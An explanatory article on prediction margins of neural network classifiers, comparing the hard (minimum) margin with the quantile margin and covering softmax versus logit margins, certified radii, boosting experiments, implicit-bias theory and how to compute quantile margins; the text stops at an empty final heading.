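# Prediction margins of neural network classifiers: from the minimum to a quantile

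## The margin of a single prediction

A classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, for example the label "cat" to a photograph. A neural network classifier computes a score for every label and picks the label with the highest score. The prediction margin of an example is the score of its correct label minus the highest score of any wrong label. The margin is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong, and its size is how far the correct label's score is ahead or behind. Learning theorists study prediction margins because many modern networks classify all of their training data correctly, so the number of training errors can't distinguish the networks that will do well on new data from those that won't.

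### Scores, training data and the generalization gap

For an input x, a network computes a list of scores f(x), where f(x)[j] is the score of label j. These scores, before any conversion to probabilities, are called logits. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the prediction, so the prediction depends only on the differences between logits.

Developers fit the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, to a training set of m correctly labeled examples. They then count errors on a test set not used in the fitting. The generalization gap is the error rate on new data minus the error rate on the training data, and developers estimate it using the test set. A network that misclassifies none of its training images and 8% of its test images has an estimated gap of 8 percentage points.

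A training error of zero is weak evidence about that gap. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) that the same architecture can reach zero training error on both real and random labels, although random labels contain nothing to learn that would carry over to new images. They looked for quantities that differ between the two trained networks, and several of these use the prediction margin. Since m examples give m margins, comparing networks also requires reducing the margins to one number.

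### The definition and a worked example

For an example x with correct label y, the prediction margin is

f(x)[y] − max over j ≠ y of f(x)[j].

Suppose a network has three labels, and that two photographs both show a cat.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Predicted label | Prediction margin | Top score minus second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Cat | 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
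| Second photograph | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Fox | 1.0 − 4.0 = −3.0 | 1.5 |

A prediction is correct if its margin is positive and wrong if its margin is negative. If the margin is zero, the correct label ties with a wrong one, and the prediction depends on how the software breaks ties. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) counts a tie as an error.

The size of the margin is the correct label's lead or deficit in logits. For the first photograph, the difference between the cat and dog scores would have to shrink by 2.0 before the two labels tied. Training tends to widen this lead. For one example, the usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, can be written as log(1 + Σ exp(f(x)[j] − f(x)[y])), where the sum runs over the wrong labels. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) uses this form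 to point out that minimizing the loss pushes up every difference between the correct score and a wrong score. The loss keeps falling as these differences grow, even after the prediction is correct.

*Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (Wei and Ma, 2021) defines the "output margin" as the larger of zero and the quantity above, so the second photograph would score 0 instead of −3.0. The two definitions agree for a network without training errors, but otherwise this one gives every misclassified example a margin of 0, whether the network was narrowly or badly wrong.

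### The gap between the top two scores

The last column of the table gives the top-two gap, which is the highest score minus the second highest. It can be computed without the correct label and is never negative. When the prediction is correct, the gap equals the prediction margin. When the prediction is wrong, the two differ. The second photograph has a gap of 1.5, which looks like a fairly comfortable decision, but a prediction margin of −3.0. The prediction margin of an error is always less than or equal to the negative of the gap, and the two are equal when the correct label came second.

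The terminology is inconsistent across papers. Brooks and colleagues use "logit margin" for the margin defined with the correct label, while Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, use the same term for the top-two gap. Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, call the top-two gap the "classification margin" and study it as a measure of how well a prediction survives bit flips in the memory that stores the weights.

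The top-two gap is the natural choice when the correct label is not yet known. In active learning, where a developer chooses which unlabelled examples to pay someone to label, *Minimum-Margin Active Learning* (2019) builds on an older strategy of picking the examples with the smallest gap. In selective prediction, a system answers when the gap is wide and otherwise passes the case to a person. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *One Score, Two Decisions* on a diagnostic program that ranks candidates from a patient's symptoms. The program's first choice was right in 13.3% of ultra-rare cases, and in 29.0% of the 10% of cases with the widest gaps.

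That is a real gain, but most of the confident answers are still wrong. A wide gap can also depend on something irrelevant to the label, such as the background of a photograph. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) examined image classifiers on photographs that pair land birds and water birds with land or water backgrounds. They set a threshold on the top-two gap meant to accept about 80% of the images. The combination of bird and background with the lowest acceptance rate fell 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate, depending on the model, and changing the background behind the same bird changed the gap. Neither problem arises in quite this form for training data, because the prediction margin uses the correct label, but a large positive margin still does not show whether the network relied on the bird or the background.

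### Logits or probabilities

Many programs convert logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The softmax margin is the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of a wrong label. For the first photograph, the cat has probability 0.87 and the dog 0.12, so the softmax margin is 0.75. Softmax preserves the order of the labels, so softmax and logit margins always have the same sign, but only the softmax margin is limited to values between −1 and 1.

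As Jiang and colleagues note for the top-two gap, the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a constant factor called the temperature (1 in ordinary softmax). In the example, log(0.867 / 0.117) is 2.0, which is the logit margin. The softmax denominator cancels in the ratio, so the logit margin depends on only two labels, whereas the difference between the probabilities keeps the denominator and therefore depends on all the labels.

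With two labels this makes no difference to rankings. The softmax margin is then a fixed increasing function of the logit margin, and Sahoo and colleagues accordingly treat the largest softmax probability and the top-two gap as the same ranking on their two-class bird data. With three labels the rankings can conflict. Take two networks and one example whose correct label is the first:

| | Logits | Logit margin | Softmax margin |
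|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2.0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| Network B | 1.8, 0, −5 | 1.8 | 0.72 |

Network A has the larger logit margin, but network B has the larger softmax margin because A assigns some probability to both wrong labels, whereas B assigns almost none to one of them. If every training example had these scores, the smallest margin and every quantile would be larger for A when computed from logits and larger for B when computed from probabilities.

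Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can also change the softmax ranking, though it changes no prediction. If we multiply the logits of both networks by 5, A has the larger softmax margin too, at 0.99986 to 0.99975. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) found the same effect within a single classifier in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*. They took the best possible linear classifier for an artificial four-class problem and multiplied its logits by factors from 0.1 to 4. The order in which three softmax-based confidence scores would reject examples changed with the factor. They also proved that as the factor grows without limit, all three scores end up ranking examples exactly as the top-two logit gap does.

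Large logits can also make softmax margins hard to tell apart. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes softmax probabilities as saturating quickly away from the point where two labels tie. With two labels, for example, logit margins of 10 and 20 both give softmax margins that round to 1.000. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) observes that when logits are large, the top probability approaches 1 for both correct and incorrect predictions.

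Logit margins avoid saturation, but they depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit doubles every margin without changing any decision, which is why generalization bounds divide the margin by a measure of the size of the weights. This scaling never changes the order of examples by margin within one network, and it is simple to correct for. The work on quantile margins uses logit margins.

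### Distance to the decision boundary

In its older, geometric sense, "margin" means the distance from an example to the decision boundary, the set of points where the classifier's decision changes. Between labels i and j, the boundary consists of the inputs where f(x)[i] = f(x)[j]. The distance is the length of the smallest change δ for which x + δ lies on the boundary. For an image, δ is a list of changes to pixel values, and its length is usually either the Euclidean norm or the largest change to any one pixel. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) warn in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that margins in the output space and in the input space are "very different" despite the shared name.

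Computing a logit margin takes a single run of the network, but computing the exact distance to a deep network's decision boundary is intractable in general, so researchers bound or approximate it. If an attack finds a small change to x that flips the label, the size of that change is an upper bound on the distance, because the boundary lies somewhere between x and the changed input. Ngnawé and colleagues and *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) both use attacks for this purpose.

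For a linear classifier, whose score for label j is the inner product of x with a weight vector w[j], the distance has an exact formula. In Euclidean norm, the distance to the boundary between y and j is

(f(x)[y] − f(x)[j]) / ‖w[y] − w[j]‖.

The numerator is a logit difference, and the denominator is the rate at which that difference can change as x moves. Elsayed and colleagues extend the formula to deep networks by replacing the weight vectors with the gradients of the two scores at x. This treats the network as linear near x, so the result is only as accurate as that approximation. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) uses the same first-order distance to flag examples whose label may change when a network's weights are stored at lower precision. *Neural Expansion* (2026) bounds the distance along one chosen direction, also by dividing the logit margin by a rate of change.

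Each layer of the network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes it on, so we can also measure the distance at a hidden layer, by finding how far that layer's list must move before the final decision changes. The computation after the last hidden layer is linear, so the exact formula applies there. Ngnawé and colleagues add that if the weight vectors of all pairs of labels are equally far apart, the top-two gap is a constant times the distance at that layer. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) measured distances at several layers and concluded that one layer was not enough to predict the generalization gap well.

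Wei and Ma define an all-layer margin by disturbing all layers at once. They add δ₁, δ₂ and so on after the layers, each scaled by the size of that layer's input. The margin is the smallest value of √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) among the additions that produce a wrong label. They introduced it because bounds based on the output margin become complicated for deep networks, and some grow exponentially with depth.

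### From a logit margin to a guaranteed radius

A logit margin implies a minimum distance to the decision boundary if there is a limit on how fast the scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L, in Euclidean norm, if moving the input by a distance r never moves the list of scores by more than L·r. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that if such a network's prediction margin at an input is larger than √2·L·r, the label stays the same everywhere within radius r of that input.

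The argument is short. Let M be the prediction margin at x, let δ have length at most r, and let Δ[j] be the change in the score of label j between x and x + δ. For any wrong label j, the lead of the correct label at the new point is

f(x)[y] − f(x)[j] + Δ[y] − Δ[j] ≥ M − (|Δ[y]| + |Δ[j]|).

The Lipschitz condition implies that Δ[y]² + Δ[j]² is at most (L·r)², so |Δ[y]| + |Δ[j]| is at most √2·L·r. In the worst case, the correct label's score falls by L·r/√2 and the wrong label's score rises by the same amount, so the lead at x + δ is at least M − √2·L·r. This holds for every wrong label, so the prediction margin at x + δ is positive whenever M > √2·L·r. With M = 2 and L = 4, the prediction stays correct at any distance below 2 / (√2 × 4), or about 0.35.

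Without L, the margin does not guarantee any distance to the decision boundary. For example, a classifier with one input number x and two scores, x and 0, has its boundary at x = 0. At x = 2, the logit margin is 2 and the boundary is 2 away. If the first score is changed to 100x, the point x = 0.1 has a margin of 10, but the boundary is only 0.1 away. In any network, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 multiplies every margin and L by 100 without moving the boundary.

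In practice, the main weakness of the guarantee is the estimate of L. A standard upper bound multiplies together a bound for each layer, which assumes that every layer stretches the same small change by its own worst-case factor. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much this weakens the guarantee on a small image network with ordinary training, using a variant that treats each wrong label separately. The median radius they could certify was 0.012, while the median change an attack needed was 0.97, about eighty times larger. Overestimating L accounted for a factor of roughly 40 in this gap. When they trained the network to keep margins large relative to L, the median certified radius rose to 1.02. Smoother networks can be less accurate. On a larger network for reading house numbers, the same training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.3% to 96.4%.

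Hein and Andriushchenko earlier replaced the global constant with a local one, the fastest rate at which the difference between two scores can change inside a ball around x. Their local values were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. Their guarantee equals the true distance for linear classifiers.

Even a correct L gives only a lower limit on the distance, which is not enough to rank examples. Ngnawé and colleagues stress that of two examples in the same network, the one with the larger logit margin may lie closer to the boundary without breaking the Lipschitz condition. In networks trained to resist attacks on two standard sets of small images, they found that the top-two gap and the estimated distance mostly ranked examples alike, with correlations of up to 0.86, but the relation was much weaker in two of the models. These results do not carry over to networks without such training.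 *Softmax is not Enough* makes a stronger assumption, that distance is proportional to the largest logit. This cannot hold in general, because adding a constant to all logits raises the largest one without moving any boundary.

### Two senses of "robust"

The word "robust" has different meanings in the two literatures that use margins. In statistics, a robust summary is one that a few odd data points cannot change much. Neyshabur and colleagues use this meaning when they propose "a more robust notion" of margin that lets a small fraction of training examples fall below it, and some papers call the quantile margin the "robust margin" for the same reason. In work on attacks, robustness concerns altered inputs. Hein and Andriushchenko, for example, call a classifier robust at x if small changes to x do not alter the decision.

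Neither property implies the other. In the one-input example, the classifier with the score 100x could have margins near 10 on almost all of its training data. A summary that excludes a few exceptions would then be near 10 whether or not those exceptions were present, but changing the input by 0.1 would be enough to reach the boundary. Conversely, a network that withstands every small change to its inputs may still have a minimum margin of −10 because of a single mislabelled training image.

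The notation is also confusing because ε has two meanings. In the literature on attacks, it usually stands for the radius within which the label must not change. For quantile margins, it is the tolerance, the fraction of training examples allowed to fall at or below the reported margin, and "robust" refers only to those examples.

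## Why the smallest margin is a fragile summary

The classical way to reduce m margins to one number is to take the smallest. The hard margin of a network is

min over i = 1, …, m of ( f(xᵢ)[yᵢ] − max over j ≠ yᵢ of f(xᵢ)[j] ).

If the smallest margin, also called the hard margin, is positive, the network classifies every training example correctly, and the correct label's score exceeds every other label's by at least that margin. Neyshabur and colleagues divided the size of the weights by a margin to compare different networks, because the size alone mostly reflects how long training ran. They considered using the hard margin but noted that it is very sensitive to extreme points and depends on the size of the training set.

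### One example can set the value

Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs, and 9,999 of them have margins between 4 and 16. The remaining photograph shows a cat, but someone labelled it "dog" by mistake. The network gives it the scores cat 12, dog 2 and fox 1, so its margin is 2 − 12 = −10, and the hard margin is also −10. If someone corrects the label without changing the network, the photograph's margin becomes 10 and the hard margin rises to about 4. The correction raises the average margin by only 20/10,000, or 0.002.

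A better network can have a lower hard margin. If further training raised the cat score of the mislabelled photograph from 12 to 20, its margin would fall to −18.

Ambiguous images cause a milder version of the same effect. A photograph of a cat and a dog might score 6.1 for cat and 6.0 for dog, which gives a margin of 0.1 or −0.1 depending on the label the annotator picked. Both values are far below 4, so this one photograph would set the hard margin. A large network may also learn the wrong label of a mislabelled image and give it a small positive margin. The hard margin then depends on how far training pushed the scores of that image, and the margins of the other 9,999 images could all double without changing it.

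### The minimum falls as the training set grows

The smallest margin tends to fall as the number of examples grows, even if none of them is odd. Suppose the margins are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and let F(t) be the probability that a single margin is at most t. The minimum of m margins is above t only if all m are, which has probability (1 − F(t))^m. For any fixed t, this probability shrinks toward zero as m grows.

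The expected minimum is 10 minus 3 times the expected maximum of m standard normal draws. That expected maximum is 2.51 for 100 draws, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000.

| Number of margins | Expected minimum | Chance that at least one margin is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 35% |
| 10,000 | −1.6 | 99% |

The distribution is the same in every row, so its 5th percentile is 5.1 regardless of the number of draws. The minimum also varies between samples of the same size. With 1,000 margins, it falls between −1.7 and 1.8 in nine samples out of ten, so the minimums of two samples can easily differ by 2.

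Real training margins are not independent, because training fits the network to all the examples together. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is also largest for low-margin examples, so training raises the low end of the distribution most. A network that fits all its data has a positive hard margin whether it has 100 examples or 10,000. The table therefore does not predict the hard margin of any real network. It applies more directly to test examples. The network is fixed before testing, so the test margins are independent if the examples are.

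Adding examples can never raise the hard margin of a fixed network, whether or not the examples are independent. Retraining on the larger set changes every margin, so the hard margin could then rise or fall, but a larger set will usually contain more mislabelled and ambiguous images. In one experiment, Neyshabur and colleagues trained the same architecture on subsets of different sizes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the hard margin, it would be difficult to distinguish a change in the network from a change in the number of examples.

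### Breiman's boosting experiments

The best-known evidence against the minimum as a predictor of test error is older than modern neural networks. It comes from boosting, a method that trains a series of simple "base" classifiers and combines them by a weighted vote. Each new base classifier concentrates on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. With two labels, written +1 and −1, the margin of an example is

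y · Σ αₜhₜ(x) / Σ αₜ,

where hₜ(x) is the vote of the t-th base classifier and αₜ is the weight of that vote. Dividing by the total weight keeps the margin between −1 and 1.

The standard algorithm, AdaBoost, often continues to improve on test data after its training error has reached zero. Schapire and colleagues argued in 1998 that this happens because further rounds increase the margins. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested the idea with an algorithm called arc-gv, which pushes up the minimum margin directly. It differs from AdaBoost only in the weights of the votes. AdaBoost uses

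αₜ = ½ ln((1 + γₜ)/(1 − γₜ)),

where γₜ is the edge of the base classifier, meaning the weighted share of examples it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. Arc-gv subtracts the same expression with γₜ replaced by the current minimum margin of the combined vote. A base classifier therefore gets a positive weight only if its edge exceeds that minimum. If the edges are large enough, the minimum margin converges to the largest value that any weighted vote can reach.

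Breiman ran arc-gv and AdaBoost for 100 rounds on decision trees, and the clearest results came from trees with 16 leaves. Arc-gv had larger margins throughout the distribution but a higher test error than AdaBoost on almost every data set. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was "not complete".

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the comparison on five data sets, again with 16-leaf trees, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The difference in margins took 500 rounds to become clear.

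| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Minimum margin, AdaBoost | Minimum margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
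| Splice (DNA sequences) | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin and the higher test error on all five data sets. Reyzin and Schapire attribute the higher error to the depth of arc-gv's trees, shown in the last two columns. Breiman had tried to control the complexity of the trees by fixing the number of leaves, but arc-gv still produced deeper trees, which use more tests to make a prediction and can fit the training data more closely. To check this explanation, Reyzin and Schapire compared the training and test errors of the individual trees. On the breast cancer data, the average difference was 3.5 percentage points for AdaBoost's trees and 4.1 for arc-gv's, and arc-gv's difference was also larger on the other four data sets. The learning theory behind the margin explanation is consistent with arc-gv having both a larger minimum margin and a higher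 test error, because its error bounds depend on the complexity of the base classifiers as well as on the margins.

The explanation fits the row for handwritten 1s and 7s less well, because arc-gv's test error there is almost twice AdaBoost's even though the depths differ by only 0.06 and the train-test differences by only 0.1 points. The experiment also gives no reason to prefer another part of the distribution to the minimum. Arc-gv's margins were larger throughout, so choosing by a quantile would also have led to the wrong algorithm.

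Reyzin and Schapire's second experiment does distinguish the minimum margin from the rest of the margins. They replaced the trees with decision stumps, which all have about the same complexity because each makes a single test, and ran 100 rounds in each of 100 trials. Arc-gv now had the larger minimum margin on three of the five data sets, but AdaBoost had a much larger average margin on all five. On the splice data, the minimum margins were −0.01 for arc-gv and −0.07 for AdaBoost, while the averages were 0.06 and 0.21, respectively. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four data sets, by between 0.02 and 0.69 percentage points. Arc-gv did slightly better on breast cancer, with an error of 4.15% compared with AdaBoost's 4.29%.

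These differences are small, but their direction suggests that arc-gv reduced the margins of most examples to raise the lowest ones, with little or no benefit. Reyzin and Schapire suggested that algorithms that maximize the average or median margin might do better than either arc-gv or AdaBoost. They left open whether arc-gv could ever produce larger margins overall without using more complex base classifiers. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues later used a different point of the margin distribution to prove a sharper error bound than Breiman's minimum-margin bound, and concluded that the minimum may not be crucial.

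Neural networks can show the same pattern. Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *Rethinking Breiman’s Dilemma in Neural Networks*, trained two five-layer image networks on CIFAR-10 after randomly permuting 10% of the labels. They divided the margins by an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant. In the narrower network, with about 93,000 weights, the test error began to rise after about 10 passes through the data. The high margins began to shrink at about the same time, but the low margins kept improving, so only the high margins indicated the overfitting. In the wider network, with 5.8 million weights, low and high margins all kept improving as the test error rose, so choosing a different quantile would not have revealed the overfitting.

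### The case for the minimum

The main argument for the hard margin is that it defines the maximum-margin classifier, which is central to learning theory. Take a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x for examples x with labels y = ±1. Here y(w·x) serves as the prediction margin, and y(w·x)/‖w‖ is the distance from a correctly classified example to the boundary. The maximum-margin classifier, also called the hard-margin support vector machine, uses the w that puts the boundary as far as possible from the closest training example. Rescaling w does not move the boundary, so we can fix the smallest y(w·x) at 1 and find the shortest w that satisfies y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every example. Only the closest examples, called support vectors, affect the answer.

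Ordinary training finds the same classifier even though the objective doesn't explicitly require it. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied logistic regression, which amounts to training a linear classifier with two-label cross-entropy. They assumed that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some w classifies every example correctly, and that nothing in the objective penalizes large weights. They proved that under gradient descent ‖w‖ grows without limit, while the direction w/‖w‖ converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. The result also covers more than two labels and other losses with a similar exponential tail.

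An example with a large margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m). Suppose two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. With the exponential loss, their contributions are proportional to 0.37 and 0.14 when ‖w‖ = 1, so both matter. When ‖w‖ = 10, their margins are 10 and 20, and the closer example contributes about 22,000 times as much. As the weights grow, the closest examples determine almost all of the change in w.

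The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) argues that gradient descent finds a large-margin classifier among the many that fit the training set, and that standard bounds imply such classifiers generalize well to new data.

For neural networks, the known results are weaker. They apply to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A network of L layers with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers by zero, has this property if it has no bias terms. Biases in later layers and connections that skip layers usually break it. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, restate the main theorem, which combines work by Lyu and Li with work by Ji and Telgarsky. It assumes two labels, the logistic or exponential loss, and gradient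 flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the loss at some point becomes low enough to guarantee that every training example is correct. The weights θ then converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, known as the KKT conditions, of this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the support vector machine's optimization problem with a network in place of w·x. At a KKT point, the weights are a sum of the gradients of yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) with nonnegative coefficients, and the coefficient is zero for every example whose margin is above the minimum. The examples with the smallest margin therefore shape the limiting network. If one of them is a mislabelled image, the hard margin is sensitive to that image partly because the classifier is too. This is a better argument for using the minimum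 than the fact that training tends to increase it.

However, Vardi and colleagues note that a KKT point need not even be a local optimum. They also proved that a large margin in this problem does not imply a large distance to the decision boundary. Their proof covers two-layer ReLU networks with d inputs, trained on about d nearly orthogonal examples of length √d. For every KKT network in this setting, adding or subtracting a single small vector flips the predictions for all the training examples. The size of this vector does not grow with d, yet another network can classify the same data and withstand changes of size proportional to √d.

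Two papers extend the theory to other training methods. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers two widely used optimizers. It also shows that, for any algorithm, if the loss goes to zero and the weights line up with the negative gradient, then a limiting direction with a positive margin is a KKT point. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) obtains a similar result for a family of methods, with ‖θ‖ in the problem above replaced by a different measure of size. The meaning of "maximum margin" therefore depends on how we measure the size of the weights, and that measure can differ between optimizers.

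### Networks stopped at a finite time

All of these theorems describe a limit, and training approaches it very slowly. In the linear case, the norm of w grows like log t, where t is the number of steps, and the distance between the direction of w and the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves the same rate for steps so large that the loss does not fall steadily. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) studies how the rate depends on the tail of the loss. Variants that take larger steps as the loss falls can reach a rate of 1/t for linear classifiers.

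Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that the slow rate also occurs in a nonlinear network. Their network has two ReLU neurons and takes a single number as input. It is trained on two examples, at −1 and +1, so the best boundary is at 0, 1 away from each. They assume the exponential loss, a fixed step size of at most 0.5, and starting weights that already classify both examples correctly with a loss below 0.5. For almost all of these starting weights, gradient descent converges to the best boundary, but the shortfall in distance after t steps shrinks only like 1/ln t.

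The cause is visible in the formula for the boundary,

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the neurons' weights and b₁ and b₂ are their biases. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows only like ln t. In a simulation of 10,000 random starts, 2,368 runs fitted both examples, and in more than a tenth of those the numerator settled at 1 or more in absolute value. Bringing the boundary within 0.01 of its best position would then require a denominator of about 100, which at this rate of growth takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps. A network this small proves nothing about the speed of larger ones, though Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster.

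The hard margin of a network trained for a finite time is difficult to interpret. Before normalization, it mainly measures training time. Late in logistic regression on separable data, it grows by about ln 10, or 2.3, with each tenfold increase in the number of steps, whatever the data. Dividing by ‖w‖ removes this growth, but the normalized margin still depends on how far training has progressed. With a small enough step size, logistic regression approaches the same direction from every starting point, so any difference in normalized hard margin between two runs on the same data reflects only how close each is to that limit. Nonlinear networks can approach different KKT points, and their normalized hard margins may differ for that reason, but at a finite time this effect is mixed with differences in training progress.

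The theorems also allow the other margins to shrink. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, a linearly separable task, and tracked the distances from the training images to the boundary. The minimum distance kept rising toward the support vector machine's value, as the theory predicts. But the average distance dropped sharply after the first few passes through the data and kept falling even after the training error reached zero. It also fell on the test images. Judged by the minimum alone, the classifier improved throughout training, even though most of the images were getting closer to the boundary.

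## How the quantile margin is defined and computed

The quantile margin allows a small fraction ε of the training examples, called the tolerance, to have margins at or below the reported value. For a training set of m examples, Neyshabur and colleagues define it as the "lowest value of γ such that ⌈εm⌉ data point have margin lower than γ", where ⌈εm⌉ is εm rounded up to a whole number. In practice, we sort the m prediction margins and take the k-th smallest, written M(k), with k = ⌈εm⌉.

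Suppose a network has the following margins on 20 training examples:

−4.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.1, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.0, 4.4, 4.6, 4.9, 5.2, 5.5, 5.8, 6.3, 6.7, 7.2, 7.9, 8.1

With ε = 0.1, k is 2, so the quantile margin is 1.2, while the hard margin is −4.0. If the example with the lowest margin is a mislabelled image and correcting its label changes its margin to 6.0, the hard margin rises from −4.0 to 1.2, but the quantile margin rises only from 1.2 to 1.5.

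Researchers on boosting had already used the same quantity. Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, define the "kth margin" as the k-th smallest margin in the sample, so k = 1 gives the minimum. They choose the rank k, whereas Neyshabur and colleagues choose the fraction ε. This matters when training sets differ in size. If margins are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, the 10th smallest is typically about 6.1 among 100 examples, 3.0 among 1,000 and 0.7 among 10,000. The margin at a fixed rank therefore falls as the training set grows, much as the minimum does, while the margin at a fixed fraction settles near one value.

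### "Below", "at most" and ties

Taken literally, the 2017 definition has no solution. In the example, two margins must be lower than γ. 1.2 fails because only −4.0 is lower, but 1.21, 1.201 and 1.2001 all work, and there is always a lower value that also works. Replacing "lower than γ" with "at most γ" solves the problem. Zhu and colleagues define the quantile margin this way, as the smallest γ for which the fraction of margins at or below γ is at least q. This is M(k) with k = ⌈qm⌉.

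The quantile margin can also be defined as the largest γ with at most εm margins strictly below it. If εm is a whole number, this gives M(k + 1), which is 1.5 in the example. The error bound of Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues, as Gao and Zhou restate it, uses a margin of this kind. The two versions differ by one rank, which hardly matters in a large training set. Among 10,000 margins from the normal distribution above, neighbouring values near the 5th percentile are about 0.003 apart.

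Ties can change how many examples are below M(k), or at or below it, but they don't affect its value. If the four lowest margins were −4.0, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2, the quantile margin for ε = 0.1 would still be 1.2, but 20% of the examples would be at or below it. In general, fewer than εm examples are strictly below M(k), and at least εm are at or below it. Exact ties are rare among logit margins unless the training set contains duplicate images. They are common among softmax margins, many of which round to 1, and under Wei and Ma's definition, which gives every misclassified example a margin of 0.

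### Percentiles in software

The default percentile method in software may not return M(k). In the Python library NumPy, the default method, "linear", takes the value at position (m − 1)ε + 1 in the sorted list, interpolating if the position isn't a whole number. With 20 margins and ε = 0.1, the position is 2.9, so NumPy returns the value nine-tenths of the way from 1.2 to 1.5, or 1.47. The method "inverted_cdf" returns 1.2, which matches the definition. Whenever εm is a whole number, the default position is k + 1 − ε, which is almost one rank too high.

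The difference is largest at the bottom of the distribution. For example, if the lowest two of 1,000 margins are −10 and 4 and ε = 0.001, the definition gives k = 1 and a quantile margin of −10. NumPy's default gives 0.001 × (−10) + 0.999 × 4, or 3.99. The outlier still counts, with a weight of 0.001, so a lowest margin of −10,000 would change the result to −6.0.

### Small training sets

Whenever εm is at most 1, k is 1 and the quantile margin is the hard margin. Neyshabur and colleagues describe tolerances between 0.001 and 0.1 as reasonable and report that their results hardly depended on the choice. With a tolerance of 0.001 and 1,000 training examples, k is 1, so a single mislabelled image can still set the margin. With 10,000 examples, the same tolerance gives k = 10, which is enough to exclude nine bad examples.

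The quantile margin excludes j bad examples with very low margins only if k is at least j + 1, so εm must be greater than j. If 2% of the labels are wrong and all of those examples have low margins, ε must be above 0.02.

### Computing it

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Fix the network's weights and switch it to test mode.
2. Compute the logits of all m training examples.
3. For each example, subtract the highest logit of any wrong label from the logit of the correct label.
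4. Set k = ⌈εm⌉ and select the k-th smallest result.

Test mode matters because some layers behave differently during training. Dropout sets randomly chosen internal values to zero, so the same image would get a different margin on each run. Batch normalization rescales internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch, so an image's margin would depend on which other images were in the batch. In test mode, dropout is off and batch normalization uses stored averages. Most of the networks in Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments had both kinds of layer.

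The weights change after every batch, so margins recorded during the last pass of training to save time come from many slightly different networks.

Step 4 takes little time, since selection algorithms find the k-th smallest of m numbers in average time proportional to m, without sorting the whole list. Running the network m times takes almost all of the computing time. Floating-point errors can make k wrong. For example, 0.07 × 100 gives 7.000000000000001 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds up to 8 instead of 7. It is safer to work out k by hand or to round off such errors before rounding up.

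### What to report

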